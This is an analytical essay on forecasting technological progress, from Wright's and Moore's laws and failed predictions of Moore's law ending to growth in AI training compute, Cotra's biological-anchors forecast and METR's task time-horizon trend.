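The cost then falls exponentially over time, with a drift of −wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for transistors. Their cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate g of 0.582 a year, and w was 0.849, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 44%. Multiplying the two gives a drift of −0.494, close to the −0.498 measured directly from the cost data.

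Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies and gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. It still did only slightly better than extrapolating the trend over time. A 2008 test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but Lafond and colleagues think their own result is typical of products whose cumulative production grows smoothly.

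Cumulative production adds up all previous years, so one good or bad year changes it little. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for production but only 0.13 for cumulative production. When production grows at a nearly constant rate, the effect of making more chips is very hard to separate from the effect of time passing.

The laws give different predictions if production growth changes. If the logarithmic growth rate of transistor production halved from 0.582 to 0.291, Moore's law, which extrapolates over time, would still predict a 145-fold fall in cost over ten years, while Wright's law would predict a 12-fold fall. The idea that a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it also relies on Wright's law, and it requires that higher production causes lower costs rather than only resulting from them.

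American weapons production during the Second World War helps separate the effect of growing production on cost from the effect of other changes over time, because the government decided how many weapons to make largely without regard to cost, and production did not grow exponentially. According to RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law Part 1*, researchers who studied such a case found that growing cumulative production explained about half of the fall in cost, and other factors that changed over time explained the rest. If chips are similar, slower sales would slow the fall in transistor costs but not stop it.

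A forecaster using Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, an October 2026 study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that models with the same learning rate give very different cost forecasts depending on how much experience with one design or in one region lowers costs in others. Forecasters face the same choice with chips, since a manufacturer may learn only from its own production or also from its rivals'.

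A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also predict production, which can be harder than predicting cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They also warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the research group Ember, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the projection will prove far too high.

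Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, replace the exponential with an S-curve, which levels off as a technology approaches its full use. They tested the method on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, by forecasting from earlier data and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when they forecast decades ahead from the point where a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. All 120 technologies had matured by the time of the test, so the result does not show how well the method would work for a technology that fails early. The forecasts also cover how widely people use a technology, not how good or cheap it becomes.

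### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Energy costs provide the best comparison between simple extrapolation and expert opinion. Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists how likely they think various future costs are. The others came from four models that extrapolated cost trends, either over time or as deployment grew, using data up to various past years.

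The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges missed more often because they were generally narrower and understated the uncertainty.

Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market changes affected the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, because one surprise about climate policy could have made most of the forecasts wrong. The longest forecast covered only ten years, and the researchers do not claim that models would beat experts everywhere.

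*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which together pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The article instead uses a learning curve to forecast $27 in 2050, with costs falling by 28% per doubling of cumulative production and production growing by 60% a year. But those two rates would bring the price from $100 to $27 by about 2030, and to about 30 cents by 2050. The $27 forecast makes sense only if production growth slows a great deal, and a forecaster has to judge how much it will slow.

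Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The chip industry's 1994 roadmap included some forecasts that were too optimistic and others that were too pessimistic.

Specialists seem more useful when they answer questions about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that estimates a learning rate from specialists' answers about how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. In a later check on solar and wind power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. When a new technology has no cost history to extrapolate from, this kind of judgement may be the best guide available.

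### Dated predictions that Moore's law would end

Experts have predicted the end of Moore's law for most of its history. According to Scientific American, Moore said in 2015 that exponential growth can't last forever. He was certainly right, but his prediction can't be tested because it didn't include a date.

Other predictions were about limits. In 1999, David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs studied the thin layer of silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's gate. They calculated that the layer could not work below 0.7 nm, about four atoms thick, and that the industry was on course for less than 1 nm by 2012. In 2001, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger warned that, if trends in power continued, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. In a 2013 talk, Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then working for the Pentagon's research agency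 DARPA, said Moore's law would probably end in 2020 or 2022. He expected economics to stop the industry before physics did. The table lists these predictions with earlier ones.

| Year | Who | Predicted limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 and 1988 | IBM scientists | Ten more years | The trend outlived both dates |
| Before 1997 | Moore | Features of 250 nm | The industry passed 250 nm in 1997 |
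| 1994 | Many experts at the roadmap meeting | Chips would stop quadrupling in complexity every three years before 2010 | Memory slowed in the early 2000s |
| 1999 | Muller and colleagues | Silicon dioxide too thin to insulate, around 2012 | Intel changed the material in 2007 |
| 2001 | Gelsinger | Too much heat, by about 2005 | Clock speeds stalled from 2004, but transistor counts kept growing |
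| 2001 | Kurzweil | Transistors stop shrinking by 2019 | They shrank further, but more slowly |
| 2013 | Colwell | Cost, at "7 nm" or "5 nm", in 2020–2022 | "3 nm" and "2 nm" followed, but the largest dies fell behind the two-year line after 2020 |
| 2016 | The last international roadmap | Shrinking no longer worthwhile by 2021 | Chip makers kept paying for finer processes |

Moore's forecast of a limit at 250 nm and the roadmap's forecast of a limit in 2021 were both wrong. Muller and colleagues correctly predicted that silicon dioxide layers would stop getting thinner. Intel then replaced silicon dioxide with a material containing hafnium, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer that leaks less. Because the calculation by Muller and colleagues covered only silicon dioxide, it implied an end to Moore's law only if engineers never used another material.

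Gelsinger's warning was right about clock speed. He gave it while speeds were still rising fast, and heat stopped the rise three years later. Anyone who took it as a forecast of transistor counts would have been wrong by many doublings. The experts of 1994 were likewise right about memory chips. Colwell's case is less clear, because his dates match when the largest single dies fell behind, but he expected chip makers to stop introducing new nodes, and they have not.

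The failed predictions that Moore's law would end are a weak reason to ignore the next one, because any trend that lasts 60 years and then ends will have been wrongly declared near its end many times. The record suggests taking physical arguments about one material or one measure seriously, since these did well, while general statements that the law had ten years left did badly.

Gelsinger's forecast of clock speeds was far better than extrapolation would have been, because he understood a heat problem that could not be inferred from past speeds. Had speeds kept doubling every 2.7 years after 2004, processors would have run at about 650 GHz by 2024, instead of the 5.7 GHz that AMD reached. If clock speeds had been as erratic as costs that improve at a similar rate, the formula would have put the actual speed almost three standard deviations below its forecast.

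### What the tests imply for a trend everyone knows

Farmer and Lafond's model has no term for whether anyone knows about the trend. If publicity led companies to make a steady extra effort, the drift would already include the effect, and the forecast would stay accurate as long as the companies kept up that effort. The good average results therefore cannot show whether publicity helped any of the technologies.

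A shared target might reduce the noise in a technology's costs, since companies that speed up after a bad year and relax after a good one should produce a smoother cost series than others. Fast-improving technologies usually have more erratic costs. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship, which gives the expected noise, K, for any drift, or average rate of cost change.

| Technology | Drift | Expected K | Actual K |
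|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Transistor and hard disk costs were steadier than expected, which fits with steering. DRAM costs were not, although Flamm thought memory makers had kept to a shared timetable. Shortages and gluts probably moved memory prices more than any technical schedule could. Three series are too few to show whether steering made costs steadier. A curved fit also puts the expected K for transistors at 0.31, which makes their steadiness look less unusual.

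More importantly, companies that have steered progress at a fixed rate for decades can stop. The drift then changes permanently, which is the case the model handles worst. The forecast misses by the same additional amount each year, so the error grows in proportion to the forecast horizon τ, and its square in proportion to τ². In the ordinary formula, a longer history shrinks the τ² term. After a change of drift, a longer history makes the forecast worse, because old data bias the estimate toward a rate that no longer applies.

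If transistors kept getting cheaper at the 11% a year seen in Nvidia's best GPUs, their cost would fall tenfold in 20 years. The 95% range calculated above runs from 590-fold to 820,000-fold, and a tenfold fall is more than four standard deviations below the middle of it. GPU prices are not a continuation of the same series, but even a much faster fall would lie outside the range.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain such breaks, but argue that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting fail. Their evidence supports this for a typical technology. But most of their tests used only five past changes, which gives forecast ranges so wide that the outcome can stay within them even after a moderate shift in drift. A forecast based on 37 changes has a narrower range, so the same shift is much more likely to push the outcome outside it.

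Using less history only partly solves the problem. With five past changes, a forecaster notices a new drift within about five years, but the standard error of the estimated drift for transistors rises from about 0.04 to 0.11 a year, even without autocorrelation. Over 20 years, that alone makes the forecast uncertain by a factor of nine either way. Statistical tests for breaks help only after the break. *Who Saw It Coming?*, a 2026 study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, points out that these tests were uninformative in that case because the change came during the forecast period. It instead used forecasters' errors from the late 1970s. Someone forecasting chips could similarly draw on clock speeds and hard disks, where progress also slowed after decades of steady growth.

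Progress can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of reaching orbit has fallen faster per doubling of launched payload since about 2010 than it did before. A forecast based on the whole record since Sputnik would have underestimated the recent decline.

It helps to state the chance of a break separately from ordinary error. If a trend has a 30% chance of losing its pace in any decade, as in the invented example about famous trends, the chance is 16% over five years and 51% over twenty. The five-year range in the table would then need only a modest warning, but the twenty-year range would apply in only about half of all cases.

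## Forecasts of computing power after the slowdown in chip density

The computing power that companies use to train AI is still growing quickly, although transistor density now grows slowly. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number of calculations used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Doubling every two years would have given an eightfold increase by 2026, whereas fivefold yearly growth gives nearly 16,000-fold. A forecast made in 2020 by extending Moore's law to AI training would therefore have been too low by a factor of about 2,000, even if transistor counts had stayed on trend.

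The computing power available for AI depends on transistor density, but also on how designers use the transistors, how many bits each number takes, how many dies share a package, what chips cost and how much companies spend. Each of these factors changes at its own rate and has its own limit.

### From the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 2 petaflops, or 2 million billion calculations a second, with 8-bit numbers. Rubin, its 2026 successor, performs 35 petaflops in training with 4-bit numbers, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. The table splits this gain into four parts. The design factor is the gain left over after accounting for the other three.

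| Source of the gain | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die | 80 billion | 168 billion | 2.1 |
| Dies per GPU | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the numbers | 8 bits | 4 bits | About 2 |
| Design (calculations per transistor) | | | 2.1 |
| Total calculations per second | 2 petaflops | 35 petaflops | About 18 |

Both GPUs use dies close to the largest printable size, so the first factor comes almost entirely from density. Density doubled in a little under four years, while Moore's law would have required it to quadruple. The GPU still became 18 times as fast because the product of the other three factors was more than eight.

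Those three will be hard to repeat. In 2025 Nvidia announced a version with four dies for the second half of 2027, but another doubling would take eight. Numbers can be halved in length only twice more, from four bits to two and then one, and very short numbers make models less accurate. The design factor can run out too, like the "cleverness" in Moore's 1975 paper.

Even for one product, a forecaster could predict that the next generation will be 1.6 times or ten times better, depending on which figure they extend. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, Blackwell, and trains models 3.5 times as fast. It runs finished models five times as fast, at 50 petaflops instead of 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports Nvidia's promise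 that each token, a word or piece of a word, will cost as little as a tenth as much to process.

The forecast also depends on which chips are counted. At the rate given by Rahman (2024) in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, chips would become 20 times as fast in a decade. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's datacentre GPUs. At that rate, those GPUs would become 127 times as fast in a decade.

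### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance by multiplying each chip's calculations per second by the length in bits of the numbers used, so doubling the speed by halving the length does not count as an improvement. Rubin's performance is about 9 times the H100's by this measure, compared with 18 times if only calculations per second are counted.

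Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year.

Progress was much less steady than this agreement suggests. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, summed by year, show how price and spending contributed.

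| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Computing power bought (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2024 | 120 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 196 | 2.08 | 11.9 |

Over 2024 and 2025, buyers spent five times as much and got 2.4 times as much computing power per dollar, so they bought 12 times as much computing power. In 2024 nearly all the growth came from spending, which tripled. In 2025 spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, so cheaper computing contributed more than spending did.

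Density had little to do with the improvement in 2025, because Nvidia made Blackwell with a variant of the process it had used for the H100. The GB200, a Blackwell GPU, has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and about 2.5 times its performance on Epoch AI's measure. Its price, inferred from the price data, was roughly $37,000, only 1.4 times that of an H100 in 2025. Buyers therefore paid about 45% less per transistor, although transistors were probably not much cheaper to make. Nvidia had been selling the H100 far above its manufacturing cost, and it charged relatively less for the extra silicon in the GB200.

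A forecaster should not treat such a price cut as technical progress that will continue at the same rate. Nvidia could cut prices again, since its profits are still large, but its profit margins cannot keep falling indefinitely. Switching to Google's chips would produce another one-off gain. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but this is partly because Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300's on the price customers pay.

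### Why growth from spending has a nearer limit

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of leading training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from spending more, both to use more chips and to use them for longer.

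If spending on each training run stopped growing, training computation would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. It would increase about 7-fold in five years instead of 3,000-fold. AI computing would then return to roughly the pace of Moore's law, since doubling every two years gives just under a 6-fold increase in five years.

Budgets cannot keep rising at this rate for long. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of an economic model by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts that the pace will become unaffordable around 2030. By then each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about the same amount on data centres that serve customers.

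A simple calculation gives a similar date. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, a training run would cost $300 billion in 2030, about 1% of America's yearly output. In 2035 it would cost about $110 trillion, close to the world's yearly output.

Companies could spend somewhat more on training without increasing their total computing budgets. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and training GPT-4.5 accounted for only about 6% of that. Raising the share to half would allow a training run that costs eight times as much, but at the current pace of growth, runs would reach that cost in less than two years.

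Spending can also stop growing because investors lose confidence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and continue. One of his readers objected that nobody would then build the new chip factories that exponential growth depends on, so the computing power added each year would stay constant.

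The reader's point makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose yearly chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024. All the chips sold so far then amount to about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If sales stay at that level, the total grows by 60% in the first year, 37% in the second and 27% in the third. Alexander may still be right that AI research would continue, but anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would greatly overestimate this growth.

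### Cotra's forecast of 2020

The best-known forecast to combine these quantities is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

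Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains Cotra's method. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and then how much would be needed to train an artificial network that matches it. She made several such estimates, called anchors, and weighted each one. The largest anchor was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She reduced the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and compared it with what a company could buy, given falling prices and growing budgets. Her model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, which was also her median date for transformative AI.

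The inputs appear in Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and later data allow a comparison.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years from 2025 | Doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 |
| Cost of the largest training run | Doubles every six months, reaching $1 billion in 2025 | Grew 3.5-fold a year; about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
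| Computation needed for a given result | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Halved about every 8 months |

The forecast that spending would double every six months was impressive. It implied fourfold growth a year, close to the actual 3.5-fold, and few people in 2020 expected training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar reports that this figure was already too low in 2023.

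Cotra's trend for hardware prices was reasonable too, but her starting level was wrong. In 2022 she explained that she had used an outgoing chip whose replacement was two to three times as good for the price. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the price she had assumed, and they used about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these corrections make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper, which equals six to nine years of progress at her assumed rate. She had warned that her hardware forecasts were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's reports or interviewed specialists.

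The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compares Cotra's estimate of about 30% a year with an actual rate of about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the first model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not test their methods on it directly. But matching an old image classifier was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress was much faster on the hardest tasks.

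Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the forecast 1.3-fold, so after five years this input alone was wrong by a factor of about 65. With all inputs combined, the retrospective finds that Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate for algorithms would have raised her figure to 8.3-fold. With all the newer rates, Davidson's related model gives a date of about 2030.

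Alexander finds it encouraging for the method that a model from 2020 would have been nearly right if one of its numbers had been more accurate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that a rough estimate works only if every input is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five, but one wildly wrong input ruins the result. The article takes the evolution anchor as a sign that the process had lost contact with reality, since more than 90% of the computation it counts happened in nematode worms.

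The same article argues that Cotra missed a change in how AI improves. From 2024, companies improved models by letting them compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reader replied that running models for longer soon costs more than hiring people, so the change brought progress forward by about two years without replacing the old trend. Either way, a forecast based only on training computation would have missed the improvement.

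Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected a different problem. One suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure would have led her to adjust other inputs until the date looked respectable again. Alexander doubted this because she had hardly any other study of algorithms to choose from. But the model did leave her considerable freedom, since in 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040, through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms. Publishing each input separately limits this problem because readers can check chip prices long before they can check the date of transformative AI.

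### Moravec and the limits of hardware trends

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, before the results of this kind of forecast were known, that even a perfect hardware forecast is not enough to predict when an AI capability will arrive. The date also depends on how much researchers know about building AI and how much computation AI requires at each level of knowledge, and nobody had a graph of either.

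Yudkowsky's main example was *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. From studies of the retina, Moravec estimated that matching a human brain takes 10 trillion operations a second. Extending the trend in computing, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Affordable hardware also reached it early, since a graphics card that Nvidia sold for $699 in 2017 could perform 11 trillion 32-bit calculations a second.

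Yudkowsky compared the reasoning to an argument about energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers first had 20 watts available. AI uses electricity very differently from a brain, and he saw no reason to expect it to use computation the way a brain does.

Several people replied that he had misread Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the passage gives dates for hardware, and he read the book as expecting major effects from AI between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, found a passage in which Moravec expects machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, which means by 2038. The writer gwern added that in Moravec's later work, serious research can begin only once cheap computing exists. On these readings the forecast has not failed, but it leaves several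 decades in which AI could arrive.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware, arguing that it was the input that had changed most. Computing power had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. Christiano offered evidence from chess that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing power, while a team with modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less. But he added that software looks far more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs could not make good use of so much more computing power.

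The chess results suggest that hardware forecasts can help predict when researchers will be able to try methods that are currently too expensive, but not whether those methods will work. Cotra's report tried to make up for this limitation with an estimate of algorithmic progress, but that estimate caused most of the report's error.

### How far ahead to forecast

Forecasters can get good information about the next two years from product announcements and construction sites. Nvidia describes its GPUs a year or two before it ships them, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year, much slower than the fivefold growth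 in training computation. To sustain that fivefold growth, unless somebody builds a larger site, companies will have to use a greater share of each one for training, train for longer, or connect several sites.

Manufacturing roadmaps extend further, but imec's plan to 2041 is about density, which now contributes little to the total. Farmer and Lafond's error formula roughly estimates the uncertainty in forecasts of performance per dollar. The ranges below assume nine years of past data, from the P100 to the GB300, and prices as erratic as those of transistors.

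| Years ahead | Central forecast for performance per dollar | 95% range | Training computation if it keeps growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2-fold | 0.9-fold to 5.4-fold | 25-fold |
| 5 | 7-fold | 1.3-fold to 42-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 10 | 54-fold | 3-fold to 1,000-fold | 10 million-fold |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36 to 66% a year, would give a much narrower range of 22-fold to 160-fold after ten years. But that interval reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the past trend from twelve quarters of data, and does not allow for a change in the trend. A further warning is that the actual price of computing was outside the superforecasters' 90% range within about a year. In one team, five of the eight forecasters started from outdated prices.

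Nobody could pay for the computation in the last column, so it is not a sensible ten-year forecast. It is better to forecast price and spending separately, with a range of years for when spending growth will slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's report for using fixed rates of change for prices and algorithms instead of including uncertainty about them, which made the model overconfident. It gave only an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030.

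Spending is the most useful early sign of a change, because chip orders come before data centres, and data centres before training runs. Yearly growth in spending on AI chips already fell from threefold in 2024 to 1.6-fold in 2025, although growth in total computing power slowed much less because each dollar bought more of it. Shipments have not shown a lasting decline since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. Most of that growth came from the larger number of chips, while average computing power per chip rose by about 20%.

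Forecasters should also compare each new GPU's speed with that of earlier ones at the same numerical precision, per transistor and per dollar. If a new generation is faster only because it uses 2-bit numbers or more dies, the underlying rate of improvement has slowed, even if the advertised speed is still on trend. If performance per dollar rises while the cost of making a transistor stays the same, the seller is giving up profit, and the improvement will end when that profit runs out.

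## AI progress measures that are as widely watched as Moore's law was

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a graph of how long a task the best models can complete. The graph has become about as famous in AI as Moore's law was in chips. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the next update. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that many people first encounter the case for taking AI seriously through this benchmark.

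Moore's law had no name for its first decade, whereas METR's graph of AI progress became famous within about a year. That quick recognition makes it easier to compare progress before and after people knew of METR's trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The graph plots each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

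To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They get the same instructions as the models, and extra pay for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. An attempt that isn't finished after eight hours counts as a failure. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Because these people are new to each project, a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours. An experienced colleague might need less.

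Each model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1 and h is two hours, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. Real models are less regular than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

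The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, which is between ten and eleven doublings in six years. The table compares METR's estimates of the doubling time with that of Moore's law.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First report, models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
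| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Moore's law, 1975 version | 24 months | 1.4-fold |

The middle rows are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured public models on tasks relevant to AI research, some of them far longer and more open-ended than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Had the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in early 2025, it would have been about six hours by then.

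Even people close to the data underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed forecasts she had made that January, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because she had noticed that the trend might have sped up, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by November the best models were near the top of her range. She had underestimated a change in the trend's drift, which is the kind of error that Farmer and Lafond's model handles worst.

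### How far to trust the line

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is better established than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

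METR's time-horizon measure is least reliable for long tasks. In the January 2026 revision, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had completion times measured from people, and METR estimated the others. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the November update needed new ones. Revising the tasks can also change the trend, as in January, when the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

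A deeper objection is that doubling a time horizon from three minutes may not be the same kind of progress as doubling it from three hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how difficult 228 tasks are for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth over the next two years came from gains in this easier range. But models passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and growth didn't slow, so Fithian's finding can't explain the pace since then.

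### Is it stranger than Moore's law?

In 2025 several online commenters discussed why METR's time horizons should follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis when plotted against model release dates, since dates don't cause anything. One of them asked whether this was any more mysterious than Moore's law, which is also a line against time. He still found Moore's law mysterious, but thought the precedent made it more likely that METR's line had a real cause nobody had identified yet and was not a coincidence.

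The reply was that the two cases differ because money and talent had flowed into chips much more steadily, growing with the economy, and because the chip industry had a famous law to aim at. The discussion then turned to other straight-line trends in economics, such as one that lasted 150 years with no visible bend during two world wars. The person who raised this wasn't sure whether such trends are common or whether a few striking ones get too much attention.

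I think the point about investment is only partly right. Investment in AI has grown much faster than investment in chips did, but fast growth can be steady, and by the economists' equation any steady growth in effort eventually gives steady progress. Spending on AI chips has grown unevenly, though, much faster in 2024 than in 2025.

The dates of METR's trend let us test whether a widely watched trend continues because companies treat it as a target. The length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, before METR published the trend, so nobody could have been aiming for it. Companies were trying to make models better at programming, but they had no agreed rate to keep up with.

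The trend sped up after publication, as we would expect if companies had tried to beat it, but the speedup probably began earlier. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, METR had already noted a possible speedup in 2024 in its first report, based on only six models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025.

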